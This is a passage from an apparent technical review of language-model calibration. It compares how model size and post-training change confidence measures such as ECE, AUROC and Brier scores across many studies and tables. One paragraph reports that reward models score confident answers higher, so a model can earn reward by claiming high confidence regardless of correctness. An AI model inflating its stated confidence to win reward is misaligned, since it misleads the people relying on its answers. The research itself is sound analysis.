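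Large models do write long, coherent texts in everyday use. Cao and colleagues attribute this to two standard fixes, sampling at a lower temperature and instruction tuning. In most of the families they tested, both fixes reduced entropy but increased log loss on human text, which means the models covered less of the variety in human writing. The largest instruction-tuned models overcorrected, so their entropy fell below their log loss. Llama 3 was an exception. Instruction tuning seemed to increase its calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspected a configuration problem.

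They also prove that this trade-off can be avoided. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how much entropy would follow if the model chose it. It calibrates the model without increasing log loss, provided that the predictions of this future entropy are accurate. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary.

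This helps to reconcile the two theories. Correcting long-text miscalibration would reduce loss, but it requires predicting how an entire continuation will turn out. That isn't easy, so the miscalibration is consistent with the claim that pretraining leaves no easy gains behind. Calibration is good at all model sizes on short factual answers, where the model can anticipate its own output. It can't do this for long texts and chains of thought, and greater scale may not quickly fix the miscalibration there.

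### Calibration without discrimination

Neither theory predicts how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The adjustments in Nakkiran and colleagues' proof treat all questions with the same confidence alike so, like any rescaling of confidence, they can lower every 70% to 60% but can't identify which of those questions the model will get wrong. Better discrimination would also lower the pretraining loss, but it requires new information about individual questions, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a model will have learned it.

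This gap matters most for capable models. A calibrated model with 95% accuracy has an average confidence of 95%, but the confidence of its individual answers can vary a lot or not at all. Suppose two such models, both with an ECE of 0, each answer 1,000 questions and make 50 mistakes. One has 95% confidence in every answer, so all 50 mistakes are confident errors and a reviewer can't tell which answers to check first. The other has 100% confidence in 900 answers, all of them right, and 50% confidence in the remaining 100. A reviewer who checks those 100 answers will find every mistake.

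## Comparisons across sizes within a model family

The cleanest test of scale compares models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes. Confidence signals usually become better calibrated as models grow, although Nakkiran and colleagues found no effect of size on sampling-based calibration in base models. Much of this improvement comes from higher accuracy. The evidence that larger models are better at telling their correct answers from their errors is weaker and more mixed.

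### Option letters in base models

The claim that larger language models are better calibrated goes back largely to 2022. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens. It gave the models multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. Most questions came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks built by many research groups, and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

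ECE almost always fell as the models got larger. The largest model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA and LogiQA, a logic test that was hard for models at the time. Kadavath and colleagues note that the BIG-bench collaboration had already found the same trend in a wide range of models.

The result depended heavily on question format. Calibration was worse in BIG-bench's default format, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out its choice in full. Without listed options, Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibration at all, because the model has to divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved calibration.

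Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt performance the most. On MMLU, accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. A model can choose between listed answers just by comparing them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each answer is right.

Higher accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the good calibration in the lettered format. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG-bench tasks. If the models had been equally confident on every task, calibration error would have been much larger on the hard ones, so they must have been less confident on tasks where they were more often wrong. This result doesn't show how well confidence separated right from wrong answers within a task.

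### P(True) in base models

The same study introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Each model answered trivia questions, arithmetic problems, GSM8K maths problems, short programming problems (HumanEval) and questions about a missing word in a passage (Lambada), then graded one of its own answers. These judgments improved with size in almost all cases. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than the model's answers overall, and this difference also grew with size.

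When the prompt contained no worked examples from the task, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) clearly separated right answers from wrong ones but was badly calibrated. For example, almost all of its arithmetic answers had a P(True) above 50%. Adding worked examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC.

The small models could look well calibrated on GSM8K, HumanEval and arithmetic just by giving every answer a P(True) close to zero, because they got almost every problem wrong. A model that is right 2% of the time and always gives a P(True) of 0 has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.02. A larger model that solves 40% of the problems would need almost perfect discrimination to match that Brier score. Brier scores on these tasks therefore make the effect of size look worse than it was.

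Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size grade answers written by models of every other size. Larger models were better graders, with higher AUROC, but answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the grading. Scale therefore has opposing effects on self-grading, because a larger model is a better grader but its own answers are harder to grade. Between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the improvement in grading outweighed the added difficulty, and AUROC rose even for models grading their own answers. The balance may differ in much larger models.

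Kadavath and colleagues also sampled 200 answers per question and measured their entropy, expecting varied answers to indicate that the model didn't know the answer. On HumanEval, the AUROC of this signal fell as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs, so varied answers no longer meant that the model couldn't solve the problem. Grouping answers by meaning should help, but for programs this requires recognising when two pieces of code do the same thing.

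### Size and training time in Pythia

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) controlled better for training differences by using Pythia, a family of open base models made for research. Its eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same data in the same order. The researchers measured confidence using token probabilities.

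On next-token prediction for ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and only slightly lower in larger models. This fits the theory that pretraining produces calibration on the task the models are trained on. Size had a stronger effect when the models had to produce the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, where larger models were more accurate and better calibrated.

The MMLU result is harder to interpret because all eight models scored only slightly above chance. ECE still fell steadily with size, as confidence moved into a lower and narrower range, closer to the models' poor accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of their own limits. But a model that gave each of four options a 25% probability on every question would have an ECE near 0 without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The study measured ECE but not AUROC,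 so it can't show whether the larger models could tell them apart.

Longer training had a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter model saved at points from 256 to 143,000 training steps. On ordinary text, ECE settled at a low level early, while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, accuracy barely rose, but ECE kept falling until the final version, when it rose. They thought this might be overfitting, but there were no later versions to check. Among the four other families they tested, ECE fell steadily with size in Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5, and with some exceptions in the first LLaMA models.

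These early findings were about token probabilities, mostly in base models. Most people use post-trained models and can see only the confidence the model states. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that stated confidence was usually a multiple of five between 80% and 100%. ECE fell and AUROC rose from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but those models differed in much more than size. Later work tested several sizes from each family, which made it easier to see why ECE was falling.

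### Stated confidence and rising accuracy

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The test questions were 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA. For each question, the model had to give an answer letter and a whole-number confidence score. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the version used always listed the right answer first.

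| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
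| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

ECE fell in 15 of the 16 steps from one size to the next. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions. The larger models became better calibrated because they gave similar confidence scores and were right more often, not because they were more cautious.

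Simple arithmetic shows how far this effect can go. Suppose a family of models states 90% confidence in every answer, whatever the question:

| Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

As accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, ECE falls from 0.40 to 0 and the Brier score falls by more than three quarters, but AUROC stays at 0.5.

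Above 90% accuracy, ECE starts to rise again because the models are underconfident. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 got all 108 questions right with an average confidence of 78.6%, so its ECE was 0.214. Gemma 3 4B had about the same ECE on ARC, where it got over a quarter of the questions wrong.

Gemma 3's results on ARC are close to the simple model. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the three Gemma models, this sum is 94%, 95% and 96%, while accuracy rises from 25.5% to 89.2%. The same calculation suggests why Qwen2.5 3B was an exception to the trend in ECE. Its average confidence would be about 98%, compared with 87% or 88% for the 1.5B model, so between the two sizes, confidence would have risen slightly more than accuracy.

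Stated confidence also barely changed with question difficulty. Qwen2.5 7B answered 87.9% of ARC questions and 69.2% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, and its ECE was five times as high on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues found no such pattern across BIG-bench tasks when they used option-letter probabilities.

A small amount of labelled data can give small models most of the calibration benefit of size. Shen used 200 labelled questions from each dataset to rescale confidence with Platt scaling. After rescaling, ECE on the ARC test questions was 0.022 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.033 for the largest. For Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 0.687 to 0.030. Discrimination stayed the same because the rescaling preserved the order of the confidence scores.

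AUROC rose fairly steadily with model size only in Qwen2.5, from about chance to 0.655 on ARC and 0.629 on TruthfulQA. In the Llama models, accuracy on ARC almost tripled while AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.54. Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.640 on TruthfulQA but only 0.509 on ARC, where its stated confidence was close to useless for finding mistakes. It made about 137 mistakes on ARC, so a difference of 0.03 in AUROC could easily be due to chance.

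The improvement in Qwen2.5 is modest. Shen used a statistical procedure to choose a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate below 20%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 14B answered 43.6% of the questions, with an error rate of 14.2% on those, compared with 21.5% on all questions. It had to abstain on more than half of the questions to cut its error rate by about a third. Under this rule, no other model could answer any TruthfulQA questions.

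### Discrimination in other families

Other studies of stated confidence also disagree about size. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on maths before any further training. Between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 44.0% and ECE fell from 0.531 to 0.474, but AUROC also fell, from 0.691 to 0.640. These results come from one run on one subject. AUROC may have fallen because the larger model no longer made the most obvious mistakes, which would fit Kadavath and colleagues' finding that answers from larger models are harder to grade.

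In the medical reasoning test, GPT-5 had a much higher AUROC than the smaller GPT-5-nano (0.919 against 0.644). In the previous generation, however, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano had a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1-mini (0.873 against 0.786). Each model answered only 108 questions, which is too few to establish a trend in either direction.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) let models withdraw answers and measured how much more often they withdrew wrong answers than right ones. The difference rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family, from 17 percentage points for the smallest model to 28 for the largest. In Gemma it stayed at 17 or 18 points from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In Qwen it fell from 30 points at 80 billion parameters to 11 at 480 billion, but the largest Qwen model was a coding specialist, so the fall may not be due to size alone.

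*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models generally answered questions about medical images more accurately, but neither ECE nor AUROC followed the same trend when confidence was estimated by sampling. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Larger and newer models were generally no better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, although larger and newer versions of Anthropic's Claude were better.

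The evidence for a signal similar to P(True) is more favourable but limited. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers. The checks were more reliable in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but across all the families tested, reliability didn't rise consistently with size.

Brier scores improve more consistently with size. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model of each generation had a lower (better) Brier score in every family. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that calibration error and Brier scores fell with size in most open families, for every method of computing confidence it tried. As in the fixed-confidence example, these improvements could come entirely from larger models being right more often.

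The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier work consistently found an association between model size and metacognitive ability, but that the evidence consists of few data points. Most come from models below 9 billion parameters or from large commercial models of undisclosed size, with few in between.

### Separating true statements from false ones

*Truth in Contrast* provides a broader test of discrimination, but for statements that the models didn't write. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They measured how likely a model found each statement after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:", and again after one that called it false. For a statement $y$ with $L$ tokens, the score is

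$$E(y) = \frac{1}{L}\Bigl[\log q(y \mid \text{true}) - \log q(y \mid \text{false})\Bigr], \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-E(y)}}$$

$E$ is an average over five wordings of the introductions. If the average log-probability per token is −2.0 after "true" and −2.4 after "false", $E$ is 0.4 and the confidence that the statement is true is about 60%.

The comparison covered Qwen 3 from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 from 0.8 billion to 9 billion, and Gemma 4 at about 2, 4 and 12 billion. AUROC generally rose with size in both Qwen families. In Gemma 4, the 4-billion-parameter model had a higher AUROC than the 12-billion-parameter one. The results for each size combine base and instruction-tuned models, eight languages and several prompt formats, so it is unclear from these results why the smaller Gemma model scored higher.

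The method had a lower ECE than the alternatives at every size, but a low ECE was sometimes misleading. Averaged over all models, ECE was better in Hindi than in English (0.060 vs. 0.158), but AUROC was worse (0.581 vs. 0.778). About half of the statements were true, so a model with confidence close to 50% for every statement gets a low ECE even if its confidence barely separates true statements from false ones.

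AUROC here also has a different meaning, the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one. This is closer to accuracy on a true-or-false quiz than to error discrimination. A larger model that knows more facts should do better on it even if it is no better at recognising its own mistakes, so the Qwen results are mainly evidence of greater factual knowledge.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

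Confidence scores can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones well just by tracking how hard each question is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Each question has a chance of being answered correctly, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and confidence equals that chance regardless of the answer given. This confidence has an ECE of about 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It would help a reviewer choose between questions, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

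To test how much a model's predictions depend on its own knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues trained base models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly, given only the question. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". After training only on trivia, larger models generally had higher AUROC on other kinds of tasks too. The 52-billion-parameter model reached 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on Lambada.

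A further experiment compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, the average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46.3% for A and 40.9% for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 40.8% for A and 47.7% for B. Each model's predictions therefore partly reflected its own knowledge, but the differences of five to seven points are small. The predictions probably depended mostly on features that make a question hard for both models. Because the experiment used only one model size, it doesn't show whether the model-specific part of the predictions grows with scale.

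| Signal | Range tested | Calibration as size increases | Evidence of better self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probabilities in base models | 70 million to 52 billion | Usually improves | Some, because confidence adjusts to the difficulty of the task |
| P(True) in base models | 800 million to 52 billion | Generally improves with worked examples | Strongest, because AUROC rises on the models' own answers |
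| Sampling-based confidence in base models that answer directly | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | No trend | None from calibration |
| Stated confidence in instruction-tuned models | 0.5 billion to 14 billion | Usually improves because accuracy rises | Modest in Qwen2.5, little in Llama 3, inconsistent in Gemma 3 |

The P(True) result is the best evidence that scale itself can improve a model's ability to recognise its mistakes. It comes from one family of base models trained by 2022, and the largest had 52 billion parameters. For stated confidence, lower ECE in larger models is weak evidence of self-knowledge unless AUROC is also higher.

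## The same model before and after post-training

Developers of open models often release a base model alongside its post-trained version. The two have the same size and pretraining, so any difference in confidence comes from post-training. After post-training, most models answer more questions correctly, but their token probabilities are less well calibrated, mainly because they put more probability on their top answer. Rescaling the probabilities can undo much of this loss of calibration. Post-training also seems to reduce error discrimination, although fewer studies have measured that.

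### Why post-training sharpens the answer distribution

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, each labelled with the response that a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these preferences as scores. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point.

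Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability for an answer $y$, $r(y)$ the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has the probabilities

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a calibrated starting model gives the first one a probability of $p$. Suppose also that the raters have no better evidence than the model, so they prefer the first answer in a share $p$ of comparisons. In the usual setup, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds of the preference, which here is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The odds after training are then

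$$\frac{\pi(\text{first})}{\pi(\text{second})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

When $p$ is 60% and $\beta$ is 0.1 (a common setting for DPO), the model becomes almost 99% confident in an answer that is right 60% of the time. The objective rewards the preferred answer but does not reward an accurate probability.

In this idealised case, post-training has the same effect as a temperature below 1, and dividing the new logits by $1 + 1/\beta$ restores the original probabilities exactly. Real rewards also depend on tone, length and format, and raters sometimes have information that the model lacks, so confidence changes by different amounts on different questions. No single temperature can undo that. The order of the answers by confidence can also change, which can make confidence better or worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

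Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence after preference training to the preference collapse described earlier. For a pair of responses, the trained model favours the preferred one more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi(\text{preferred}) + \pi(\text{rejected})} \;>\; \text{share of people who prefer it}$$

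They argue that this behavior carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a similar argument about PPO and a related algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An answer that scores even slightly above average becomes more likely with each update, so a small advantage can grow into near certainty. Across several open post-trained models, they found that confidence was close to 0 where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly 1 once accuracy passed a threshold.

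Reward models can also distort the confidence a model states in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models used for PPO tend to score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct. A language model can then earn more reward by claiming high confidence in everything, which would hurt discrimination as well as calibration.

### The early evidence

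The best-known before-and-after comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Two diagrams for a subset of MMLU plot the probability the model gave each option letter against how often that option was right. The pretrained model's points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, and its ECE was 0.007, compared with 0.074 after post-training. The diagrams don't measure discrimination.

Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine later model families or releases, including Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and found no calibration results. They call their review illustrative, so it may have missed isolated cases. Outside researchers can't make the comparison themselves for the leading commercial models because the base versions aren't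 public. Almost all the paired evidence therefore comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their preference-trained model's option-letter probabilities looked badly calibrated, but that applying the same temperature of 2.5 on every test largely fixed them. With two options, this temperature turns 99% confidence into 86% and 90% into 71%. We would expect a single temperature to work this well if preference training had sharpened the model's probabilities by roughly the same factor on every question.

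Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied instruction tuning and preference training separately. Instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration, especially when another model had written the training text, and preference training added little. In the Mistral-7B comparison described earlier, however, the large deterioration came with DPO. One study used token probabilities and the other used sampling, and their training data also differed, so neither establishes which stage is usually responsible.

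Zhu and colleagues' result also needs a different explanation from the one above, because instruction tuning by imitation uses the same loss as pretraining. The training text may be narrow and full of confident answers to questions that the model can't answer reliably. Imitating those answers would teach the model to be confident without teaching it the facts.

### Paired measurements on newer open models

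*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, using the probabilities the models assign to the option letters. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the standard markers that distinguish the user's text from the assistant's, it tests each post-trained model both with the plain prompt used for the base model and with the template.

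| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained with plain prompt | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
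| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The paper reports that post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and roughly tripled average ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193. The chat template added another 0.027 to ECE and 1.1 percentage points to accuracy.

Within each family, ECE rose less in the larger model, mostly because that model made fewer mistakes. If a model is completely certain of every answer, its ECE equals its error rate. With the chat template, ECE was about 53% of the error rate in both Llama models, 82–89% in the Qwen models and 96–100% in the Gemma models. By this measure, size made little difference within a family, and both Gemma models were almost completely certain of nearly all their answers.

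This calculation assumes the ECE values cover only the model's chosen answer. The paper describes scoring all four options for each question, but that method could not produce a Brier score as high as Gemma 3 4B's 0.416 at 58% accuracy, so the table probably covers only the chosen answers.

The same study measured the models' confidence in each of the four options in turn, using P(True), a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". With the plain prompt, post-training raised ECE for all six models and all three signals. For percentages, average ECE was 0.39 in the base models and 0.61 in the post-trained models with the template. These values are high because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that states 90% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.65.

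Part of the problem is that post-trained models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. Moving the same answer from the user's message to the assistant's raised P(True) by an average of 16 percentage points and confidence stated as a phrase by 27 points, though Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence rose by less than 3 points. The researchers inserted every option as the assistant's answer, including options the model would not have chosen, so the effect comes from who seems to have given the answer.

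Presenting a model's answer as the user's is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. It lowered ECE by 0.10 for P(True) and by 0.26 for phrases. This is not evidence that the models became better at recognising errors, because they were overconfident to begin with, and anything that lowered their confidence in all their answers would have reduced ECE.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three pairs of base and post-trained models with about 8 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday reasoning. ECE was higher after post-training in all six comparisons, averaging 0.177, compared with 0.056 for the base models. Accuracy rose in five of the six.

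### A test where the pattern breaks down

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, got a mixed result. The models read commands to a voice assistant and had to write one of 60 labels, such as "alarm query". Confidence was the probability of the whole text that the model wrote. Across eight pairs, post-training raised ECE in five and lowered it in three:

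| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 |

The averages are almost identical, at 0.209 before post-training and 0.211 after. The test has 500 commands, so the large improvements in the two bigger Qwen models are unlikely to be due to chance.

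These results probably differ from the multiple-choice results because of the base models. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.021 on MMLU-Redux but 0.396 on these commands. It labelled 68.8% of the commands correctly, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.312. The base model must therefore have been underconfident on many commands.

This makes sense for a model that only continues text. The prompt contained no worked examples, so the model may have given substantial probability to other wordings or to text that wasn't a label. Post-training teaches a model to answer in the requested form, which moves that probability to the labels. Sharpening makes calibration worse when confidence is already about right, but can improve it when confidence starts too low.

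The study is weaker evidence about what happens to a well-calibrated base model. It covers one dataset, and a label's probability depends on how many tokens it has. Still, the study shows that post-training does not harm calibration for every signal and task.

### What rescaling can restore

Kong and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each post-trained model, using labelled questions from the same benchmark as the test.

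| Model | Test | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, post-trained and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.111 |

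After rescaling, average ECE was 0.051, slightly lower than for the base models. Much of the miscalibration in these models was therefore general overconfidence, as in Kadavath and colleagues' model three or four years earlier.

Temperature scaling works less well when the temperature is fitted to text unlike the test questions. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted a temperature to the responses in a general instruction dataset and tested it on MMLU, where it lowered the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat only from 0.298 to 0.270. Most tokens in an ordinary response carry no answer or fact, so a temperature that suits the whole response can leave the tokens that do overconfident.

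Their own adaptive method trains a small extra network to choose a different temperature for each token, and it brought ECE down to 0.125. It doesn't change which token ranks highest at any point in a response, but it can change which answers have the most confidence, and not always for the better. For Llama 2 13B Chat on trivia, a single temperature and the adaptive method had similar ECEs (0.065 and 0.061), but the single temperature had the better Brier score (0.185 against 0.200). The adaptive method probably made confidence less informative there.

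Rescaling normally requires questions with known answers, but Kong and colleagues show that a calibrated base model can sometimes replace them. In their example, a post-trained model gives a 10% chance of success in half the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. A calibrated base model gives 50% every time. Since the base model is calibrated, the true success rate is 50%, so the post-trained model must be miscalibrated.

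The smallest correction that removes the contradiction raises the 10% predictions to 20% and the 70% predictions to 80%. If the base model is calibrated, this lowers the Brier score by 0.01, whichever cases turn out to be successes. Kong and colleagues prove that a correction based on unlabelled data can be guaranteed to improve the predictions if and only if the two models' predictions contradict each other in this way.

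On MMLU-Redux, the method reduced ECE from 0.166 to 0.022 for Ministral 3 and from 0.253 to 0.134 for Llama 3.1. The method depends on the base model being well calibrated on the task, which the voice-assistant results show is not always the case.

### Whether discrimination is lost as well

Poorly calibrated chat models can still have informative token probabilities. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut et al., 2024) tested 15 chat models. The probability of the chosen option was miscalibrated in all 15, but in models that did well on the questions, it tended to be lower for wrong answers. Across models, discrimination improved with accuracy, but calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. Abstaining on low-probability answers also improved results.

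That study compared chat models with one another, not with their base versions, so a model could have lost half of its discrimination in post-training and still produced these results.

Kong and colleagues' results allow an indirect comparison, using the Brier score of constant confidence as the benchmark. If a model is well calibrated, the percentage by which it beats this benchmark measures how useful its confidence is for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For the post-trained models, the fair comparison uses the scores after temperature scaling.

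| Model | Test | Improvement on constant confidence, base | Improvement on constant confidence, post-trained and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU-Redux | 30% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Redux | 30% | 9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Redux | 30% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 16% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | CommonsenseQA | 7% | −4% |

In five of the six comparisons, confidence was less informative after post-training, often by a lot. Temperature scaling made the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B almost as well calibrated on MMLU-Redux as its base version, but it didn't recover the lost information. The model's confidence removed only 9% of the benchmark error, compared with 30% before post-training.

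The loss looks larger than it is for two reasons. Some miscalibration remained after rescaling, particularly for Ministral 3 on CommonsenseQA, and this lowers the percentages. The post-trained models also made fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may have been harder to detect. On MMLU-Redux, however, accuracy rose by only about 5 percentage points, probably too little to explain a fall from 30% to 7%.

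Srey and colleagues directly compared AUROC before and after post-training, but they used true and false statements that they supplied rather than the models' own answers. They averaged the results over 12 pairs of models. The table covers a version of P(True) that considers only the "true" and "false" options, and the contrast score, their measure based on "true" and "false" introductions.

| Signal and measure | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
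|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), AUROC | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.550 |
| P(True), ECE | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.239 |
| Contrast score, AUROC | 0.736 | 0.678 | 0.652 |
| Contrast score, ECE | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.088 |

AUROC fell at each step for both signals. With standard errors of about 0.01, the initial drop for P(True) is less certain than the drop for the contrast score. For the contrast score, ECE improved as discrimination got worse, so calibration alone would have suggested that post-training helped.

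The drop in P(True) to 0.550 with the chat template probably reflects the measurement more than what the models know. Post-trained models often begin a reply with a word such as "Sure", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point can be a poor guide to the answer they would give. The template also lowered the AUROC of the base models, from 0.782 to 0.650, which cannot be an effect of post-training because these models had none.

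### Different training on the same questions

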